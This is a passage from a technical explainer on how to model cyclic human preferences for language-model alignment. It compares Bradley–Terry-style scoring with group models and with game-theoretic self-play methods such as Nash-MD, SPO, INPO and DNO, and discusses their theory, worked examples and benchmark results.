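| Assumption | Allows cycles? | Squared error |
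|---|---|---|
| **Bradley–Terry** | no | 1/(nq) |
| **Strong transitivity** | no | 1/(nq), apart from logarithmic factors |
| **Limited nuclear norm (Lee and Chen)** | yes | 1/√(nq) |
| **Weak or moderate transitivity** | no | hardly falls if each pair has only one comparison |

Strong transitivity helps because, once the order is known, an item's probability of winning can't fall as its opponents get weaker. Its results against one opponent therefore help estimate its chances against others ranked nearby. Under weak transitivity, the order determines only which item in each pair is more likely to win. If A ranks above B, the probability that A beats B could be anything above 1/2, whatever happens in other matches, so each pair needs its own data.

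Lee and Chen prove that, under their assumption, no method can achieve an error substantially lower than 1/√(nq). Four times as much data cuts the error to a quarter under strong transitivity, but only to a half under their assumption. These are worst-case rates without constants, so they don't predict which model will perform better on a given dataset.

The best estimator under strong transitivity is impractical, though, because it would have to search through all possible orders, and 20 items already have more than two quintillion. Shah and colleagues suspect that there is no efficient way to compute it. A simpler estimator, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the table of results, is fast, but its error falls no faster than 1/√(nq). Another method learns faster when the data contain no close matches, but it takes too long to run on sets of any reasonable size.

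Strong transitivity may also be false. All seven of Gharat and colleagues' leaderboard datasets violated it, although some violations may be noise. However, Shah and colleagues cite experiments on human choices in which Ballinger and Wilcox rejected the usual formulas but found that strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny".

#### Learning the curve

A cheaper compromise keeps one score per item but learns the function f that turns differences in score into probabilities. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, starts with the usual logistic curve and alternates between two steps:

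1. Fit the scores with the current curve.
2. Sort all the pairs by their difference in score. Wherever the win rate falls as the difference grows, replace the neighbouring win rates with their average. The result is the rising curve that fits best.

Yamasaki tested the model on one season each of Premier League football, Major League Baseball and men's tennis. It usually ranked the players or teams better than Bradley–Terry did. It also predicted win probabilities better in football and baseball when there was little training data, and the improvement was more widespread in tennis. Repeating the two steps too many times made predictions worse because the curve began to fit noise, so Yamasaki used held-out data to decide when to stop.

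This model can't represent cycles, but it can still improve on Bradley–Terry. The improvement doesn't always mean that the logistic curve is wrong. Yamasaki thinks that when data is scarce, the model improves mainly because its flatter curve tones down the extreme scores that Bradley–Terry fits. These results are another reason not to treat an improvement over Bradley–Terry as evidence of cycles.

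### Does a richer model make the problem worse?

Dong and colleagues, by contrast, argue that distinguishing more answers can expose more cycles. They tested this on joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot answers. They also prove that training the representation and the reward together doesn't guarantee the best level of detail.

Their argument applies only to models that give each answer a single score. In GPM or the hybrid model, a cycle doesn't have to add to the loss, so distinguishing more answers doesn't have this disadvantage, though it may still require more data.

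The possible gain depends heavily on how strong the cycles are. If each item in a cycle beats the next with probability 0.52, as among Microsoft's search rankers, instead of 2/3, the extra loss from using single scores falls about 70-fold, from 0.057 per comparison to 0.0008. The noise from a few extra parameters could easily increase the loss by more than 0.0008.

### Modelling groups of raters

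If cycles come from pooling people who disagree, a developer can model the groups instead of the cycles. Each group g has a weight w_g and its own score s_g for every answer:

p(i,j) = Σ_g w_g · σ(s_g(i) − s_g(j)).

If three equal groups have the rankings in Condorcet's example, this formula can reproduce his cycle, with probabilities arbitrarily close to 2/3. The groups also show why the cycle exists, which a vector on a circle does not, and a system that recognizes a user's group can give that user a suitable answer.

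Groups can't explain every cycle. Each group's choices could come from a mix of rankings, so the limit on Condorcet's raters applies here too. No set of groups could fit a cycle in which each option beats the next with probability 0.8, but a GPM could.

Developers rarely know the groups in advance. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, describes methods that infer the groups. These methods estimate how likely each rater is to belong to each group, train a separate model for each group using those probabilities as weights, and then update the estimates. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies this idea to DPO.

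#### When comparisons can't reveal the groups

Very different populations can produce the same comparison probabilities. Suppose that half the customers rank the soups A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if all six rankings were equally common, or if nobody could taste any difference and everyone guessed. If each customer compares one pair and the cook doesn't record who said what, the cook can't tell these cases apart even after a million tastings.

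Two comparisons from each customer are enough to distinguish the two groups from an equal mix of all six rankings, though not to distinguish every possible mix of groups. With two groups, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. With all six rankings equally common, only a third of those who prefer A to B also prefer B to C. Chidambaram and colleagues argue for asking raters about three answers at a time instead of two. In this example, the cook would then see directly whether customers gave only two of the six rankings.

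*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) makes the related point that an even split on a single pair may mean people have firm but opposite preferences, or that they don't care and choose only because they have to. Asking the same person twice helps to separate stable preferences from guesses, and letting people decline to choose shows how many are indifferent. A better algorithm can't recover these distinctions from anonymous answers that don't record them.

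Missing information about groups can also hide which answer is better on average. Suppose that 60% of raters value A above B by 1.5 units, while the other 40% value B above A by 3. If each rater chooses by a Bradley–Terry model, A wins 51% of comparisons, although B is better by 0.3 units on average. The same 51% would result if everyone valued A slightly more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that a single language model for everybody should maximize the average reward across types of user. Anonymous comparisons can't determine this average. Even a little information about the raters improves the result, and with feedback from every type of user on each comparison, training can find the best model. Because an average of scores is a score, the ranking it gives can't contain a cycle, even where the majority preferences do. But averaging requires a common scale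 for different people's rewards, and pairwise choices provide one only under an assumed model such as Bradley–Terry.

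## How can a language model be trained on cyclic preferences?

A developer can train a language model against a copy of itself, rewarding each answer for how often it beats the model's other answers. This method doesn't require giving each answer a fixed score. In theory, it leads to a von Neumann winner, which is a random mix of answers that wins at least half the time against any single answer. Models trained this way have done well on benchmarks, but there is little evidence that they did so because the method handles cycles.

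### Two policies and a starting model

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat training as a game. They first train a pairwise preference model, then let two policies compete. For each prompt x, policy π writes an answer y and policy π′ writes an answer y′, and P(π,π′) is the probability that π's answer wins, averaged over prompts. The aim is to find

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π,π′),

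the policy that does best against its toughest opponent.

For any one prompt, a policy is a lottery over answers, so this is the two cooks' game from the proof that a von Neumann winner always exists. The solution is a von Neumann winner for each prompt. It is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

A preference model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data, so Munos and colleagues hold both players near the starting model, π₀. The first player now tries to maximize, and the second to minimize,

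P(π,π′) − β · KL(π,π₀) + β · KL(π′,π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a policy has moved from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second player's penalty has a plus sign because it helps the first player. This version has exactly one solution, which satisfies

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(w(y)/β),

where w(y) is the probability that y beats a random answer from π itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a *quantal response equilibrium*, an idea from economics in which players favour better options without always choosing the best.

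The formula is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that w(y) replaces the reward. Unlike the reward, which stays fixed during training, w(y) falls when the model starts to give more answers that beat y.

### One round of self-play

Sparring, the dueling bandit method, uses two learners. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one is enough. Two learners that start out the same and follow the same rule stay the same, so a single model can play both sides, which saves a lot of memory when the model is large. A round of their method, self-play preference optimization (SPO), works like this for a language model:

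1. The model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. A rater or preference model compares every pair.
3. Each answer's reward is its share of wins.
4. Training makes answers with higher rewards more likely.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

In the ideal version, step 4 is

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp(η · w_t(y)),

where w_t(y) is the win rate of y against the current model and η is the step size.

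Take a prompt with three possible answers and the same preferences as the three soups: A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with 0.7, and C beats A with 0.8. The von Neumann winner gives A, B and C with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. If the model starts by giving all three equally often and η is 1, the first round has this effect:

| Answer | Probability before | Win rate | Probability after |
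|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 33.3% | 0.43 | 31.1% |
| **B** | 33.3% | 0.53 | 34.4% |
| **C** | 33.3% | 0.53 | 34.4% |

The update moved A away from its target of 1/3 and raised C, which was already above its target of 1/6. The update depends only on which answers are currently winning, so it doesn't necessarily move the probabilities toward the von Neumann winner.

### Why does the model go round in circles?

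C gains at first because it beats A. As C becomes more common, B does better, since B beats C. More B helps A, and more A helps C again. With very small steps, the model in this example returns exactly to where it started and repeats the same lap forever:

| Answer | Lowest probability in a lap | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 16% | 54% | 33% |
| **B** | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| **C** | 5% | 35% | 17% |

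The model's average policy over a full lap is the von Neumann winner. Each answer's probability returns to its starting value after a lap, so all three answers must have had the same average win rate, which means that each does equally well against the average policy. That shared win rate must be 1/2, because the average policy is a mix of the three answers and wins half the time against itself. The average policy therefore wins half the time against every answer, which makes it a von Neumann winner.

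With larger steps, the laps widen. Near the von Neumann winner, a step size of 1 gives laps of about 63 rounds, each about 37% wider than the last. The average policy can still settle if the steps are small enough for the number of training rounds. With three answers, 1,000 rounds and a step size of about 0.09, the standard bound guarantees that no answer beats the average policy with probability above about 0.523.

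An average is awkward to use, though, because a developer would have to store every past version of the model and pick one at random for each answer. Much of the later work therefore tries to make the latest model itself converge.

### Getting the latest model to settle

Munos and colleagues train a language model on cyclic preferences with an algorithm called Nash-MD. In each round, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model, and the update begins from the same blend. This repeatedly pulls the model back toward the starting model and stops it from circling. After T rounds, the divergence between the solution of the penalized game and the latest model is at most 8/(β²(T+1)). With β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 8,000 rounds. The proof assumes exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for every answer, neither of which is realistic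 for a language model.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, manage without the penalty. Their *optimistic* update, which other researchers had developed for games in general, counts the latest win rate twice and subtracts the previous one:

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp(η · [2w_t(y) − w_{t−1}(y)]).

If an answer's win rate is falling, the update extrapolates the fall and raises the answer's probability by less. In the three-answer example, again with a step size of 1, this makes each lap near the von Neumann winner about 27% narrower than the last, instead of 37% wider.

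After an initial phase, the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per round. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes a fixed number of extra rounds, whereas the guarantee for the average of plain updates requires about 100 times as many rounds in total. However, the proof requires a von Neumann winner that gives every answer a positive probability. A prompt with a Condorcet winner fails this condition, because the Condorcet winner gets all the probability. So does a prompt with an answer bad enough to lose to the von Neumann winner, and almost every prompt has such an answer. The guaranteed speed also depends on the cube of the smallest probability, and with 1,000 answers that cube is at most one in a billion.

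### What does the penalty do to the solution?

Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point changes the game's solution. The table shows the probabilities of A, B and C at the new solution when the starting model gives all three equally often. The last column uses the earlier example without a cycle, in which A beats B and C with probability 0.51 each and B beats C with probability 0.99.

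| Penalty β | Cycle | Condorcet winner A |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 33%, 50%, 17% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| **0.01** | 32%, 51%, 17% | 73%, 27%, 0% |
| **0.1** | 24%, 48%, 28% | 46%, 50%, 4% |

With β = 0.1, the Condorcet winner, A, is no longer the most likely answer. The penalty keeps the model answering C some of the time, and B gains from beating C, as it did in the Borda scores. A is the most likely answer only when β is below about 0.08. A method that chooses the Condorcet winner in theory can therefore favour the Borda winner in practice, even with a perfect preference model.

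Another problem with making β very small is that the regret of standard iterative training can grow exponentially in 1/β, as *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows. The model learns only about answers it writes, so it may take a very long time to discover a good answer that the starting model almost never gives. The paper proposes adding deliberate exploration, and the regret of one version of its method grows only with log T.

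### How do the main variants differ?

| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| **Nash-MD** | plays against a blend of the current and starting models |
| **SPO** | uses win rates as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm |
| **SPPO** | fits changes in the model's log-probabilities to win rates, with no separate reinforcement learning step |
| **Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO)** | needs only the winner of each pair of fresh answers, not an estimate of each answer's win rate |
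| **Direct Nash optimization (DNO)** | adds a stronger model's answers and trains on pairs with a clear winner |
| **Optimistic update** | extrapolates from the last two rounds and drops the penalty |

SPPO comes from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), which shares most of its name with SPO but is a different method.

INPO, from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), is close to identity preference optimization (IPO) repeated with fresh data. In each round, the current model generates pairs of answers, a preference model picks the winners, and training minimizes the squared difference between the winner's lead over the loser and a fixed target. Unlike IPO, which compares answers with those from a fixed distribution, INPO compares them with the current model's answers, and this changing opponent makes the procedure a game.

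*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) has a theoretical version, whose average policy converges to the Nash equilibrium, and a practical version, which is essentially repeated DPO and lacks that guarantee. In each round of the practical version, a judge model scores several new answers from the current model and one from a stronger model. The developer keeps the pairs with large score gaps and trains the current model on them with the DPO loss. The resulting model becomes the reference for the next round.

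Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) extend INPO to image models in *Towards General Preference Alignment*. Their loss compares the new model with both the previous round's model and the original one, and a single setting weights the two comparisons. The loss resembles DPO at one extreme of this setting and pure self-play at the other. They replaced INPO's squared loss with a logistic one, which only approximates the update the theory calls for. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between images, and report consistent improvements over earlier preference-based methods.

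### What did the experiments find?

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text and used PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD, which gave the starting model a weight of 1/8 in the opponent's blend, beat an ordinary reward-trained model with probability 0.598. It also beat each of the other 12 models in the comparison, so it was the Condorcet winner. Pure self-play narrowly lost to the reward-trained model, with a win probability of 0.489. Munos and colleagues warn that the results don't show either approach is superior, because the two relied on different learned models of preference and nobody tuned the settings carefully.

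The results contain a cycle. The reward-trained model beat self-play with probability 0.511, self-play beat a version that averages past policies with probability 0.512, and that version beat the reward-trained model with probability 0.510. These margins are so small that the cycle could easily be due to chance.

Most later experiments use AlpacaEval 2.0, which by default has GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent. These are the win rates after a correction for length:

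| Method | Model trained | Opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SPPO** | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 28.5% |
| **DNO, original** | a 7B model | GPT-4 Turbo | 33% |
| **INPO** | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 Turbo | 42.6% |
| **DNO, repeated independently** | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 45.3%, up from 31.7% |
| **DNO, repeated independently** | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | 18.4%, up from 6.8% |

The rows aren't a fair ranking of the methods, because the starting models, opponents and sources of feedback differ. *S-SPPO* (2026) gives a closer comparison for one modification. It describes SPPO as prone to rapid collapse and adds a calibration step, which raises the win rate of Llama 3 8B from 38.8% to 41.0%.

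The last two rows come from *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), in which Tsai, Nanda and colleagues ran three rounds of DNO with GPT-4o as the judge. Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset reached only 37.0% with the same Llama model. With DNO, the 8B model scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B, which reached 41.4% on the same test.

However, GPT-4o wrote one of the candidate answers to each training prompt, scored all of them, and then served as both judge and opponent in the final test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models learning to write like GPT-4o. When Llama 3.1 70B scored the answers instead, the Llama model gained 8.4 points rather than 13.6. The models' answers also got much longer, from about 1,400 to 7,500 characters for Mistral. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences of a few points could be noise.

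### Do the gains come from handling cycles?

In DNO, the judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 6, and the training pairs follow those scores, so they almost certainly don't form a cycle among answers to the same prompt. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test how DNO handles intransitive preferences.

Their ablations suggest more ordinary causes. Removing the teacher's answers cut the win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, which is about what DPO reaches on a fixed dataset. Dropping pairs carried over from earlier rounds lowered it by about 10 points in the closest comparison. The number of fresh answers per prompt made little difference, and one did as well as five.

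A cleaner test would keep the training procedure the same and change only whether the preference model can represent cycles. Zhang and colleagues came close to this when they trained language models by self-play, once with a Bradley–Terry reward model and once with GPM. They report higher win rates with GPM. But GPM also scored higher than their Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench for reasons unrelated to cycles, and a more accurate preference model would probably help self-play whether or not it could represent cycles.

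Huang and colleagues report a win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval with their hybrid model, well above the rates for SPPO with either Bradley–Terry or GPM. But they also used a different training algorithm, which starts with the scores alone and gradually adds the cyclic part, so either the model or the algorithm could explain the improvement.

The test that does isolate cycles, by Swamy and colleagues, involves no language model. They combined three groups, each with a consistent ranking of three options, in various proportions that made the overall preferences cyclic. SPO learned the von Neumann winner almost exactly, while a policy trained on a reward model, which they kept updating with new comparisons, usually ended up choosing a single option. Both methods used fresh comparisons and the same learning algorithm, so only the source of the reward differed. When they instead added random errors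 to consistent preferences in robot-control tasks, SPO did noticeably worse than the reward-model method on some tasks, perhaps because fitting a reward model averages out the errors.

#### Benchmarks that can't show the benefit

A language model that learned a von Neumann winner perfectly might still not score highly on AlpacaEval. The benchmark measures the win rate against one fixed opponent, whereas a von Neumann winner maximizes the win rate against the worst possible opponent. If the opponent in the three-answer example always gives A, then always answering C wins 80% of the time, while the von Neumann winner wins only 50%.

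Evaluation can also remove the randomness. Tsai and colleagues tested their models at a *temperature* of 0.001, at which a model gives practically the same answer every time. If a model had learned the lottery in the example and always gave its most likely answer, B, an opponent could beat it 60% of the time by answering A. A better test would be to sample many answers to each of several prompts with confirmed cycles, then look for the opponent that does best against those answers.

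### What if the preference model is wrong?

Self-play removes the need for a single score, but it still needs a source of preferences. Asking people to compare every new batch of answers would be slow and expensive, so developers usually rely on a learned preference model or a judge model. The language model is then trained to match that model's preferences, including the mistaken ones.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, show that without a penalty, the solution is still the Condorcet winner as long as the preference model gets the direction of each majority right. Estimating a preference of 0.6 as 0.9 is therefore harmless, but estimating 0.51 as 0.49 can change the solution, and such reversals are likely when answers are close in quality.

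If there is no Condorcet winner, Shi and colleagues want the solution to stay within the Smith set. This requires the estimates of p(y,y′) and p(y′,y) to add up to one. Several commonly used preference models don't guarantee that, because they can have position bias.

Preference models have one advantage over Bradley–Terry scores even without cycles. Munos and colleagues point out that an ideal preference model learns the preference probability for each pair, so its predictions don't depend on how often people compared each pair. With limited data, those frequencies still affect how accurate each estimate is.

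### Should a model answer at random?

The usual objection to lotteries is that people dislike leaving a decision to chance. This objection may be weaker for language models because their answers already vary, though randomness is easier to accept in a poem than in medical advice.

Other critics want more variety than a von Neumann winner offers. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the von Neumann winner always gives that answer, while a model trained for *preference matching* would give it 51% of the time. More generally, if the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with scores r(y), preference matching requires the model to give each answer y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)).

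Shi and colleagues prove that a game can't guarantee that the target probabilities are its only solution if the payoff for one answer against another is a smooth function of the ratio between their target probabilities. The result assumes that the function is always the same and that every answer gets the same constant payoff against itself. A payoff that also depends on the total number of answers can reach the target, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown.

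The theorem applies to games without a penalty. If the payoff is the log-odds of winning, preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, β is 1 and the starting model gives every answer with equal probability, the solution of the penalized game is exactly proportional to exp(r(y)). Real starting models are far from uniform, so this avoids the theorem in theory but is not a practical method.

It also isn't obvious that a model should match the spread of opinion. If 49% of raters prefer an answer with a factual mistake, a model trained to match their preferences would repeat the mistake almost half the time. Halpern and colleagues consider a different standard, welfare, which depends on how much people value the answers they get. They write that Nash learning achieves optimal guarantees by that standard.
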